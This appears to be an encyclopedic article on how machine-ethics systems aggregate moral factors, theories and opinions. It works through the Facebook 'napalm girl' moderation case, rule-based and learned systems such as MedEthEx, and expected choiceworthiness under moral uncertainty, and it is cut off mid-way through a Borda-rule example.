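# Aggregation in machine ethics and its limits in moral evaluation

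## What moral aggregation is and what it is asked to do

Moral aggregation combines several moral inputs into one score, ranking, answer or choice. The inputs may be features of an action, such as the harm it causes or the promise it breaks. They may also be verdicts from different ethical theories, or the opinions of many people. Some AI systems reach moral verdicts this way. They give the inputs weights, which are sometimes equal and sometimes implicit in a trained model, and combine them using a rule such as a sum, a vote or a veto.

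Two research fields build these systems. According to Vishwanath and Slavkovik's *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, machine ethics researchers try to embed ethical theories in machines, while AI alignment researchers develop techniques to make AI systems behave as people intend. Value alignment is the part of alignment research that deals with human values. Machine ethics draws on moral philosophy, while alignment research draws more on political philosophy and on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many individual preferences into one decision. The boundary between the fields is loose, and some systems belong to both.

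The most common inputs are four ethical theories. Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences and favour the act that produces the most well-being. Deontologists judge an act by duties and rules. Virtue ethicists consider moral character and what a charitable or honest person would do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* defines care ethics as the view that relationships and people's dependence on one another have moral significance. These theories can support the same act for different reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), someone plainly needs help. A utilitarian points to the well-being that helping produces, a deontologist to a rule such as "do unto others", and a virtue ethicist to the charity of the act. Any of these theories, or a single value such as fairness, can serve as a moral perspective, a standpoint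 from which to judge options.

### Three stages of a machine's moral decision

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) start from a machine that has a finite list of options in some context and divide what follows into three stages.

Moral evaluation comes first. The machine identifies the morally relevant factors for each option, judges the option by them, and gives it an evaluative status, which may be a number, several numbers or only a place in a ranking. In the next stage, moral assessment, the machine classes options as permissible, impermissible, obligatory or supererogatory (good beyond what duty demands). In the last stage, moral decision, it chooses and carries out a permissible option. Practical considerations such as efficiency can affect this stage, as long as they do not override the moral constraints. If no option is permissible,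 the machine needs a fallback, such as taking the least objectionable option, asking a human or delaying action.

Separating the stages matters because the same scores can lead to different permissions. Suppose one option scores 3 moral points and another scores 4. If assessment permits anything above zero, both pass, and the machine ranks the second higher. If assessment instead requires at least 4, only the second passes.

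Formally, a moral decision situation is a tuple ⟨A, c, F, f, a⟩, where A is the set of options, c is the context, and F is the set of factors that might matter. The function f picks out the morally relevant factors for each option, and the function a returns the permissible options. Another function, d, chooses among those. In the numerical version, a has two steps. A valuation function v scores each option, and a filter then turns the scores into permissions. The prose account places scoring in evaluation, while the formal version places it in the first half of assessment. This matters little as long as scoring and filtering remain separate steps.

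### One photograph, several combining rules

Baum and Slavkovik's running example comes from a real dispute over Nick Ut's 1972 Associated Press photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. According to DW's *Facebook reverses 'napalm girl' decision* (2016), Facebook removed the picture from a Norwegian author's post about war photography. People across Norway reposted it in protest, and Facebook took down more copies, including the prime minister's. On 9 September 2016 the company reversed its decision, saying that the value of sharing the picture "outweighs the value of protecting the community by removal". This was a small aggregation, because Facebook compared two values to reach one verdict.

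In the modelled version, a content-moderation agent must either censor the post or leave it up, in the context of a news article about the dangers of chemical weapons. Baum and Slavkovik list six factors. Two are the hour of posting and the author's name, and the other four are that the photo shows a naked child, shows a living person, is in the public domain and is a historically relevant document. They treat only the naked child, the public-domain status and the historical relevance as morally relevant, and they mark each option as follows.

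| Option | Naked child | Public domain | Historical relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censor | + | neutral | − |
| Leave up | − | + | + |

Censoring the post fits the norms that protect children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up gives the public access to the document but raises concerns about dignity and exposure.

The agent then has to combine the marks. If it counts the favourable ones, censoring gets 1 and leaving up gets 2, so leaving up ranks higher. It could instead give each option the mark of its most decisive factor. Baum and Slavkovik suppose that historical relevance is decisive for censoring and the child's nakedness is decisive for leaving up. Both options then get a minus, so neither ranks higher. Other rules apply at the assessment stage and determine which options are permissible. A rule that requires at least two favourable marks permits only leaving up.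 A rule that rules out any option with a negative mark permits neither, because each has one.

| Combining rule | Censor | Leave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count favourable factors | 1 | 2 | Leave up ranks higher |
| Use the most decisive factor | − | − | Tie |
| Require two favourable factors | fails | passes | Only leaving up is permissible |
| Let any negative factor veto | fails | fails | Neither is permissible |

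The facts and the marks are the same in every row, but each rule reflects a different moral view. Counting gives all favourable factors equal weight and ignores unfavourable ones, while the veto treats a single objection as decisive. Whoever picks the rule is taking a position on how much these factors matter, even if they don't mean to.

The tie arises only because a different factor is decisive for each option. If historical relevance were decisive for both, leaving the content up would win, and if the child's nakedness were decisive for both, censoring it would win.

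The example also contains a slip. Baum and Slavkovik list the child's nakedness as the only factor relevant to censoring, yet they also give censoring a minus for historical relevance. If we follow the list and remove that minus, the count stays at 1 to 2, but the most-decisive-factor rule now favours censoring, and the veto rule permits censoring and forbids leaving the post up. Two of the four results therefore depend on whether one factor is relevant to one option, which the combining rule cannot settle.

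Weights matter in much the same way. If each plus adds one point and each minus subtracts one, censoring scores 0 and leaving it up scores 1. If the child's nakedness counts double, the ranking reverses, with censoring at 1 and leaving it up at 0.

Facebook's practice after the dispute went outside the model altogether. Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* dates the company's "newsworthiness allowance" to October 2016 and traces it to the criticism over this photo. Reviewers weigh the public interest against the risk of harm, and for sensitive material that they allow, the company adds a warning screen and can restrict viewing to adults. A screened post is neither censored nor simply left up. It might well satisfy someone who objected to both of the original options, but an agent with only two options on its list cannot find it by combining marks, whatever the rule. (The allowance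 is rare in any case. Meta documented 44 such decisions in the year to June 2025.)

### Three kinds of aggregation

So far, the photograph example has involved only value aggregation, which combines an option's morally relevant features into an overall evaluation of it. These features can be gains and losses to different people or, as in the photograph example, values of different kinds. Baum and Slavkovik connect the child's nakedness with dignity and privacy, the public domain with rights of access, and historical relevance with truth-telling and collective memory. They allow that such values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them.

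A system can aggregate values without reducing them to a single number. It can keep a separate score for each value and compare options lexicographically, starting with the most important value and using the next only to break a tie. It can also rank values conditionally, so that, for example, freedom of expression outranks privacy only when there is an overriding public interest. Baum and Slavkovik set formal conditions for such rules, for instance that adding something morally good must raise the total.

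Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across possibilities. The agent may not know the facts (who will see the post, and with what caption), or may not know which moral theory to trust. Baum and Slavkovik handle both with one formula, modelled on expected utility:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

Here a is an option, c is a possible context, and v is a way of valuing options, such as an ethical theory. Pr(c, v) is the probability of c and v together. For a moral theory, the probability is a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies each evaluation by its probability and adds up the results.

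In an invented example with a single moral theory, leaving the photo up is worth 1 if it illustrates a news report and −3 if someone has reposted it to mock the victim, while removing it is worth 0 either way. An agent that puts the chance of a news report at 0.8 calculates the expected value of leaving the photo up as 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2, so it leaves the photo up. If it puts the chance at 0.7, the expected value is −0.2, so it removes the photo.

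Social aggregation combines the judgments or preferences of many people. It includes voting and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Seth Baum, 2020) describes designing AI to follow society's aggregate views as a major approach to AI ethics, and one that raises hard questions about how to define society.

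Letting machines do what people collectively want is attractive because philosophers do not agree on a moral theory, and aggregation seems to avoid having to choose one. Baum and Slavkovik argue that someone still has to decide who gets a say, how to measure their views and which procedure to use, and that each of those decisions needs a moral justification.

The photograph example supports Baum and Slavkovik's point. If a platform asked a thousand users to vote on whether the post stays up, its designers would not need a table of marks. But each voter would have to weigh the child's dignity against the historical record before voting, so value aggregation would still take place, and the designers would see only the votes. Baum and Slavkovik ask that the assumptions of social aggregation be explicit and open to challenge, but they do not reject it on this account.

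### What the claim about aggregation says

In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), David Doron Yaacov of the University of Haifa argues that how much we can ask of such methods depends on what makes a case complex. Yaacov starts from a narrow sense of moral complexity, the plurality of conflicting moral values and beliefs. People can agree on all the facts and still reasonably rank fairness and overall welfare differently. Yaacov sees this as a feature of morality itself that more knowledge would not remove. As Baum and Slavkovik model it, the photograph case has two options, three factors and a conflict of values, so it is complex in this narrow sense and hardly at all in any other.

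Broad moral complexity includes all of this and adds many interacting factors, many affected parties, and practical constraints such as scarce resources and institutional limits. Yaacov's example is choosing a site for a new international airport. The decision affects individuals, local communities, ecosystems and future generations, and it involves environmental impact, public health, economic benefits, accessibility, compatibility with surrounding land use, and long-term sustainability.

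The list is long, but the interactions between its questions are a harder problem. Settling one question can change the moral weight of another, or whether some other decision is feasible. A site far from the city, for example, spares more people the noise but may need a new road through a wetland, and the road may bring development that changes what the nearby villages stand to lose. Someone who scored noise, habitat and access separately and then added the scores would have to redo the scoring each time one of the answers changed. Yaacov thinks compensation is not an easy solution either, because payments on this scale are blunt and statistical, and he counts their failure to reflect individual lives as a moral loss in itself.

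He claims that approaches which rely on aggregation cope better with narrow complexity than existing machine ethics models do, even the newer ones built on large language models. But he also claims that these approaches "flatten the moral landscape and cannot substitute for deep moral evaluation" when a case requires it.

Yaacov's praise of aggregation covers only narrow complexity, and he compares it only with existing machine ethics models, which leaves open how it would perform against better ones. His criticism applies only where deep evaluation is needed, so it does not count against aggregation in routine cases. He argues for both claims by discussing particular systems and imagined cases, and reports no experiment that tests either.

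"Flattening" here means the loss of morally relevant structure when different reasons are placed on one scale or merged into one output. In the photograph example, the option of leaving the post up gets a score of 2, but no one could tell from that score that a child's dignity was a reason to take it down.

Yaacov also uses "aggregation" more narrowly than Baum and Slavkovik do. He means systems that merge or add up the verdicts of several moral perspectives. Baum and Slavkovik include any integration of morally relevant factors into an overall evaluation, with or without numbers. By their definition, Yaacov's proposed system, which deliberates and then weighs reasons, also aggregates. He therefore objects to combining factors too early, or on a reading of the case that nobody has examined.

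He never formally defines deep moral evaluation, but he writes that serious reasoning about a dilemma can reveal new arguments and overlooked features, that weights assigned earlier no longer apply once the understanding of a case changes, and that a moral system must be able to assess whether both its goal and its means are permissible. A working definition that fits these remarks is *reasoning that can revise the features, options, goals and weights in a case and justify the result*.

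Someone reasoning this way about the photograph could add the warning screen to the list of options. They could also ask why the model leaves out the fact that the girl in the picture, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is still alive. Baum and Slavkovik mention this among the morally salient considerations when they introduce the case, but it has no mark in the table.

One part of Yaacov's claim follows almost directly from the definition, because a rule that takes its features, options and weights as given cannot revise them. It remains open how often real cases call for revision, and whether a system can revise its reading of a case and still aggregate at the end.

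## How systems built on rules or a single theory handle moral conflict

Yaacov compares aggregation with systems that apply a single ethical theory or a fixed set of rules, systems that imitate human verdicts, and systems that hold several theories but apply only one to each decision.

Researchers usually sort such systems with a scheme that Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed in 2005. In a top-down system, designers program in an ethical theory or a set of principles, which the system applies to cases. A bottom-up system learns from examples of human judgment and has no explicit theory. A hybrid system combines the two approaches. These labels are rough, and so is the matching of machines to theories. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), two philosophers and a computer scientist tried to classify 48 machines by the kind of ethical theory each implements.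 After several rounds, they still disagreed about four of the papers describing the machines.

### Scoring options by one theory

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, an early program that implements a simple form of utilitarianism that equates well-being with pleasure and counts everyone equally. For each action and each person it affects, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be and how likely it is. The program converts the first estimate to a number from 2 to −2 and the second to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

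In 2014, Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, and his colleagues presented a robot that estimates the consequences of its own actions. As Zhong, Song and colleagues explain in their survey *Computational Machine Ethics* (2025), a "consequence engine" loops through the robot's possible actions, simulates the outcome of each, and scores its danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If some actions would leave a human less safe than others, a separate layer of logic picks the action least dangerous to the human.

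Winfield's team tested it on small wheeled robots moving around a virtual hole. In one set of trials, the robot only had to keep itself out of the hole. In another, it had to stop a second robot, standing in for a human, from reaching the hole. The last set added another stand-in, and the robot had to try to protect both.

That last set is a real conflict, but only between two people's safety, which the engine measures in the same unit. The engine has no score for interfering with where someone wants to go by stepping into their path. Winfield accepts this sort of limit. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who says he can claim that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration without claiming that it can choose the right action all things considered. Winfield calls the robot an "ethical zombie" because hard-coded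 rules compel its choices and it can't justify them afterwards.

Jeremy aggregates in Baum and Slavkovik's broad sense, since it adds up gains and losses across people, but it uses only one moral perspective.

### Ranking rules

Other designers translate principles into formal logic and have a program derive which actions are permissible. The program may not be able to reach a verdict. Bringsjord and Taylor's 2012 logic for a war-fighting robot takes its rules from divine commands. Zhong and colleagues report that the program can check a proof that an action is permissible but cannot find one. The robot would need to find such a proof to work out whether it may destroy a particular building.

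When two rules conflict, the designer has to supply a ranking or an exception. In 2016, Dennis and colleagues ranked an unmanned aircraft's rules against damaging itself and against hitting hardware, people or manned aircraft. They also allowed it to break the legal Rules of the Air in order to follow these ethical rules. A strict ranking settles each conflict the same way every time, even when little is at stake under the higher rule and a great deal under the lower one.

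Adding up scores for ranked rules removes the priority of one rule over another. Van Dang and colleagues (2017) built a home robot on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The laws forbid harming humans, then require obedience unless it would cause harm, then require self-protection unless it conflicts with either. In Zhong and colleagues' account, the robot gives each action a score from −5 to 5 on each law, adds the three scores and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a man with heart disease orders a very salty meal. Using invented scores, if serving it gets −4 for harm, 5 for obedience and 0 for self-protection, the total is 1. If refusing gets 1, −5 and 0, the total is −4, so the robot serves the meal. Under Asimov's order, it would refuse because avoiding harm comes before obedience.

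### Learning from human verdicts

Guarini's 2006 neural network is a small example of imitation. It classifies descriptions of killing or letting die as acceptable or unacceptable, which it learned to do from labelled examples without a stated principle. A second network looks for pairs of similar cases that the first classified differently, to flag the features that made the difference. Delphi, a later and much larger system, answers free-form moral questions in everyday language.

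A network of this kind does not represent the conflicting values separately. The people who judged the training examples weighed those values, and the network reproduces their judgments. Its output has the same form for an agonising case as for an easy one. Guarini's second network recovers some of the missing reasons, but only by comparing cases.

Song and Yeung add in *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* that such a system can pick up the prejudices of the people it learns from, and that a feature missing from the training data may be decisive in a later case.

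### Mr Johnson refuses treatment

Yaacov imagines a robot in an elder-care home to show why one perspective is not enough. Mr Johnson, a resident with severe cognitive impairment, physically resists essential medical treatment during an acute episode and unintentionally endangers himself and the people near him.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, would sedate him immediately to minimise harm, though this risks psychological damage and a loss of dignity. A deontologist would be wary of violating his autonomy but would accept that someone must step in for safety. A virtue ethicist would want to preserve empathy and trust, which rules out harsh restraint and excessive sedation.

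In Yaacov's preferred response, the robot gives only enough sedation to relieve acute distress, guides Mr Johnson gently without force and reassures him. The robot intervenes mainly out of concern about harm, limits its use of drugs and force to respect his autonomy and dignity, and reassures him out of empathy. Yaacov argues that a response like this emerges only when these perspectives adjust to one another.

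The word "only" is too strong, because Jeremy's arithmetic can give the same answer from utilitarianism alone if someone lists the gentle option. Each entry in the invented estimates below is pleasure or displeasure multiplied by its likelihood.

| Option | Mr Johnson | Another resident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy sedation | −1 × 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Stand back | −2 × 0.8 | −2 × 0.5 | −2.6 |
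| Light sedation, guidance, reassurance | −1 × 0.2 | −1 × 0.2 | −0.4 |

If the user enters only the first two options, Jeremy recommends heavy sedation. With all three, it recommends the response Yaacov prefers, because fear and humiliation are bad outcomes too. Yaacov's own consequentialist is worried about them.

But Jeremy would recommend the gentle option only as long as it scored highest. If heavy sedation left Mr Johnson feeling nothing at all, its score would rise to 0 and Jeremy would recommend it instead. The deontologist and the virtue ethicist would still object to drugging a man heavily when a lighter dose and some patience would do. Their perspectives help someone think of the gentle option and still support it when the scores change.

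A rule-based robot gets stuck when its rules conflict. If one rule forbids overriding a resident's refusal and another forbids withholding essential treatment, the robot breaks a rule whether or not it treats a resident who refuses. Ranking the rules settles which one it breaks, but still limits it to those two options. If its designers foresaw this kind of case, they could add a rule requiring the mildest intervention that works, and the robot would then do roughly what Yaacov wants. A system that learns by imitating care staff would probably learn to sedate people like Mr Johnson if the staff in its examples usually did so.

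### Do pluralist systems collapse into monism?

Some machine ethics systems contain several theories or principles. Yaacov argues that they still amount to monism, meaning reliance on one moral perspective, because they apply only one perspective to each decision, typically selected by a higher-level criterion or a ranking of values. He makes this criticism of every such system he cites, including MedEthEx and Song and Yeung's model.

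The charge best fits programs that can evaluate the same act under several theories but cannot combine the results. Berreby and colleagues (2017), whom Yaacov cites, modelled a range of consequentialist and deontological principles in logic. In an example that Zhong and colleagues repeat, stealing food for a starving child is impermissible under rule utilitarianism, where the test is what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. It may be permissible under act utilitarianism, where only this theft is considered. Someone then has to decide which theory governs the case.

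Song and Yeung tentatively recommend a hybrid system, which they say still needs testing. A machine-learning component takes in information about the situation and estimates the quantities that moral rules need, such as the probability of an outcome. Explicit algorithms then apply the rules, which include maximising consequentialism, a "satisficing" version that accepts any outcome that is good enough, and contractualism. Song and Yeung treat all the rules as equally justified and choose among them by a "principle of selection". A rule is active in a given context if and only if all the morally relevant information it needs is available, or easy to obtain and calculate.

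This principle allows the system to use more than one rule. Song and Yeung illustrate this with the footbridge problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man into its path. Suppose the system can rank the outcomes but has no probabilities and no measure of how much better one outcome is than another. Its information also includes a constraint against harming people. Two rules are then active. The constraint forbids pushing the man, and maximin favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Six people die if someone pushes the man and he fails to stop the trolley, whereas five die if no one pushes him, so maximin also opposes pushing him.

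Yaacov's charge is wrong as worded, because two perspectives can apply to one decision, but the underlying complaint still holds. Song and Yeung admit that active rules can conflict, and they give no procedure for resolving the conflict. They expect such conflicts to be uncommon, since maximising utilitarianism needs so much information that it will seldom be active, and more moderate rules often agree.

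Mr Johnson's case could easily be an exception. A constraint against drugging an unwilling person would count against sedating him. Maximin would favour sedation if the worst result of waiting is a serious injury and the worst result of sedation is lasting fear. When both rules are active, the model returns no verdict. It also has no step in which one rule could moderate the other, for example by reducing the dose.

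The selection principle has another weakness besides its monism. How easy information is to get has little to do with how much it matters. A robot that can track every movement in the room but has no information about what Mr Johnson wanted before his illness could not activate a rule about respecting those wishes. If the information required is missing for every rule, no rule is active. Song and Yeung consider the danger that the wrong rule will be activated, as when an autonomous weapon sacrifices a few civilians to save more soldiers. They reply that a system with only one theory is just as risky. That may be true, but it doesn't make the availability of information a good reason for choosing a rule.

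**MedEthEx**, a prototype ethical advisor that Anderson and colleagues built, fits the charge much less well. It deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The system compares the two actions on three duties: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. Each duty is prima facie, meaning it binds unless a stronger duty overrides it.

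For each action, a user scores each duty from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for maximal satisfaction. The system learned from four cases whose correct answers came from published work by two bioethicists and from the project's own ethicist. The numbers below are the correct action's scores minus the other action's scores.

| Refused treatment | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Correct action |
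|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | −4 | −4 | 3 | Accept |
| Drug for mild relief, because of a false rumour | 0 | −2 | 2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy, because the patient denies having cancer | 2 | 2 | −2 | Try again |
| Simple facial surgery, apparently because of depression | 0 | 4 | −2 | Try again |

From these cases MedEthEx learned a set of conditions. One action is preferable to the other if its advantage on the three duties meets at least one of them:

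- autonomy is at least 3;
- nonmaleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
- beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

The health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The worker should accept any fully autonomous refusal. This principle covers all 18 cases that the scales allow.

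Only the first condition depends on a single duty. The others compare two or three duties together, and no earlier step selects one duty to govern the case. MedEthEx therefore does what Yaacov says these systems fail to do, at least within its narrow domain.

It does this without a weighted sum. Anderson and colleagues say that linear weights are not expressive enough, and two of their training cases support this, because no set of positive weights satisfies both. Let n, b and a be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4n + 4b. The chemotherapy case requires 2n + 2b > 2a, so 4n + 4b > 4a. Together they require 3a > 4a, which is impossible when a is positive.

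However, the result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 8 for autonomy, instead of the 2 that Anderson and colleagues gave it, then weights of 5 for nonmaleficence, 3 for beneficence and 4 for autonomy reproduce the learned principle in all 18 cases. The higher score makes a fully autonomous refusal outweigh everything else, a priority that is explicit in the learned conditions but only implicit in the weighted sum.

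Yaacov could reply that MedEthEx applies a single theory, because all these duties come from Beauchamp and Childress's principles of biomedical ethics. The system would then have been monist from the start, so there was no collapse. If each duty instead counts as a perspective, MedEthEx is an aggregating system by Baum and Slavkovik's definition. It would then belong with the aggregating systems in Yaacov's comparison, and he couldn't use it to show that aggregation does better than machine ethics.

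Anderson and colleagues note that MedEthEx can learn a principle only to the extent that ethicists agree about the cases. Its two options are also fixed. Mr Johnson's case falls outside its domain because he is not a competent patient. If a user entered his case anyway, describing him as someone whose refusal is not fully autonomous and who faces serious harm, MedEthEx would recommend trying again to persuade him. That recommendation is humane, but it may not help with a man who is lashing out.

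### What rules do better

A written rule lets people see in advance what a machine will do and check afterwards why it did it. A hospital could read MedEthEx's four conditions, object to one and see which cases a change would affect. Zhong and colleagues count this transparency among the main strengths of logic-based systems. Systems that aggregate can also be transparent if their weights are published. Neural networks differ most from rule-based systems in this respect, because their developers often cannot say how the inputs led to the verdict.

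Rules can also support formal guarantees. Dennis and colleagues (2015) rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine in a form suitable for model checking, a method that examines every possible execution of a modelled system. They proved, among other properties, that if the robot selects an action after predicting that the human will fall into the hole, it has predicted the same result for every other action. An average score on a test set cannot give that assurance. The proof covers only the model, though, so a robot that mispredicts where the human is walking can satisfy the property and still let the person fall.

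The guarantee matters most for prohibitions. In a plain weighted sum, a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty, as the salty meal showed. A rule that removes an option before scoring starts prevents this. Yaacov's proposed system includes such a barrier, excluding some arguments and positions as impermissible before it weighs the rest. But a firm prohibition also applies in cases where it shouldn't. Song and Yeung give the example of a machine that may not harm one innocent person even to save a whole country's population.

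How quickly a system can decide depends on its rule. A driving program that brakes when something appears less than 40 metres ahead needs almost no computation. A utilitarian program that has to predict every consequence for everyone may need more information and computing power than anyone can supply. In Mr Johnson's case the simple rule has a practical advantage, because the robot has to act while he is struggling. In Yaacov's account, the robot reaches the gentle response through "real-time deliberation", but he also says that deep reasoning is a duty only when time permits.

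Most of the machines in this section belong to the past, though Yaacov thinks their main weaknesses persist in systems built on large language models. The rule-based tradition has had little testing. Nearly half of the top-down papers in the 2025 survey by Zhong and colleagues contain no evaluation, often because the researchers had not finished building what they proposed. Most bottom-up papers do include one, but they generally measure agreement with human opinion rather than whether the system is right. The field also has no standard metric, so Yaacov's "better" does not rest on a common test.

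Zhong and colleagues favour more work on hybrids that start from explicit principles and supplement them with data. One such hybrid is Ramanayake and Nallur's 2024 system for elder care, in which a robot follows top-down rules by default but can deliberately break one in particular circumstances, drawing on expert knowledge of earlier cases. This makes the robot somewhat less predictable, because users have to know the exceptions as well as the rules.

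## Weighting moral theories by confidence

Song and Yeung's hybrid returns no verdict when two active rules conflict, and the programs that judge a theft under two kinds of utilitarianism leave the choice between them to someone else. A system could instead apply all of its theories to every decision and weight each one by how likely it is to be correct. The best-known rule of this kind is maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend it as the default way to act when we don't know which moral theory is right.

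MEC needs a credence for each theory, and the credences must add up to 1. It also needs choiceworthiness scores, which represent how strongly each theory supports each option. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies each theory's score by the credence in that theory and adds up the products:

E(a) = Σ Cᵢ · CWᵢ(a)

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a according to theory i. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total. Baum and Slavkovik's formula for uncertainty aggregation reduces to this one when the facts are certain and only the theory is in doubt.

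### An option that neither theory ranks first

Suppose a machine has a credence of 0.5 in a utilitarian theory and 0.5 in a duty-based theory. Its three options have these invented scores.

| Option | Utilitarian theory | Duty-based theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 |

MEC selects B. A machine that follows only the utilitarian theory selects A, and one that follows only the duty-based theory selects C. A machine that contains both theories but applies only one to each decision sometimes selects A and sometimes C, but never B, even though B is nearly as good as A by utilitarian standards and nearly as good as C by duty-based standards.

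The credences don't have to be equal for B to win. If p is the credence in the utilitarian theory, the totals are 10p for A, 8 for B and 10(1 − p) for C, so B wins whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8. MEC doesn't reward compromise in itself, so B still has to score well. If both theories gave it 4, its total would be 4, and with equal credences A and C would tie for first at 5 each.

This is the clearest case for Yaacov's claim that aggregation handles narrow moral complexity better. The facts are settled, only the values conflict, and the weighted sum selects an option that a machine applying one theory at a time cannot reach. B resembles the light sedation in Mr Johnson's case, and as with Jeremy, someone has to include it among the options to be evaluated.

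MacAskill and colleagues give an example with the same structure. Susan is split evenly between the view that a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and the view that it has significant value. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both. MacAskill and colleagues think she should take the third, even though she would then be certain to do something slightly wrong. They call such an option "appropriate" and keep "permissible" for the verdicts of individual theories.

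Because of this distinction, a machine has to combine the scores from different theories before it removes any options. MacAskill and colleagues generally count an option as permissible only if no other option scores higher on the theory in question. If the machine first removed every option that any theory forbids, it would remove A, B and C and have nothing left to score.

### Why not follow the most likely theory?

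A simpler rule, which MacAskill and colleagues call My Favorite Theory, is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. Its recommendations depend on how finely someone divides the theories. In one of their examples, Sophie has a credence of 40% in a non-consequentialist theory, which forbids killing one person to save ten, and 60% in utilitarianism, which requires it. Under this rule, she should kill. She then learns that there are two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and gives each 30%. Non-consequentialism is now her favourite theory, so she should refrain, although she is as confident as before that killing is right. Under MEC, the two versions together have the same weight that utilitarianism had before.

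Another rule avoids this problem by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, but it still ignores how much is at stake. Suppose one option is slightly wrong according to a theory with 51% credence, and the only alternative is gravely wrong according to a theory with 49% credence. The rule selects the alternative because it is two percentage points more likely to be permissible. MacAskill and colleagues think it is reckless to ignore the stakes in this way.

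They also argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. People can assign a probability to a moral theory even if it is necessarily true or necessarily false. The claim that the 1000th digit of π is a 7 is also necessarily true or necessarily false, but a person who has not worked out the digit should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7.

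In another case, Sophie is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her doubt is factual, about chickens' experiences, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, describe MEC as a view that many people treated as the default but few had argued for.

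### Bogosian's case for uncertain machines

In 2017, Kyle Bogosian proposed building this kind of uncertainty into machines. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) reports that he thought this would address two problems. The first is that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and can turn a design question into an ideological conflict. The second is that if opinion is widely divided among moral theories, a machine that follows just one is unlikely to make the right decision.

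Takeshita and colleagues cite a survey of philosophers in which 32% supported consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. If each theory's share of support were its probability of being correct, a machine built on virtue ethics, the most popular theory, would have a 63% chance of following the wrong one.

Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, who edited the special journal issue that included Bogosian's paper, raise several objections in *Editor's Introduction*. They point out that the approach seems to assume that one moral theory is correct and that each candidate has some probability of being the correct one, which many moral theorists would contest. They also think its mathematical style suits consequentialists, who are more open to compromise than people who hold some duties to be absolute.

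Another objection is that people who disagree about theories will also disagree about credences, then about how to settle that disagreement, and so on. Bogosian accepted that this would lead to some errors but saw no alternative. Boddington and colleagues reply that keeping a human involved in the decision is a familiar alternative. That is a good answer for a hospital advice system like MedEthEx, but it helps less with a care robot that has seconds to act. The human who takes over may also be just as unsure which theory is right.

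Designers can set the credences in several ways. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggest using the system designer's own beliefs or a survey of the people affected. Bogosian suggested, among other methods, using the share of philosophers who endorse each theory. In *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021), Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus sort a society into a few classes with distinct moral preferences. But the share of people who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. A machine that treats that share as a probability performs social aggregation, even if its designers call it uncertainty aggregation, and they then have to justify whom they asked.

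### Theories that only rank the options

MEC requires each theory to measure how much better one option is than another, but some theories only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is probably one of these. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they see no sense in asking which gap is bigger. Bostrom (2009) makes a related objection in *Moral uncertainty*: on many moral theories, people should not always maximise expected utility, so simply putting these theories into an expected-utility formula contradicts them from the start.

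For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use a voting method called the Borda rule. If a theory's ranking has no ties, an option gets one point from that theory for every option ranked below it. If there are ties, the rule also subtracts a point for every option ranked above it. The decision-maker multiplies each theory's points by their credence in that theory, then adds up the results for each option.

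In one example, a judge is very confident that a defendant is innocent. If she acquits him today, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. She can acquit him, convict him, or order a retrial, which would make a riot much less likely.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 0.35 | convict, retrial, acquit |
| A form of common-sense morality | 0.34 | retrial, acquit, convict |
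| A deontological theory | 0.31 | acquit, retrial, convict |

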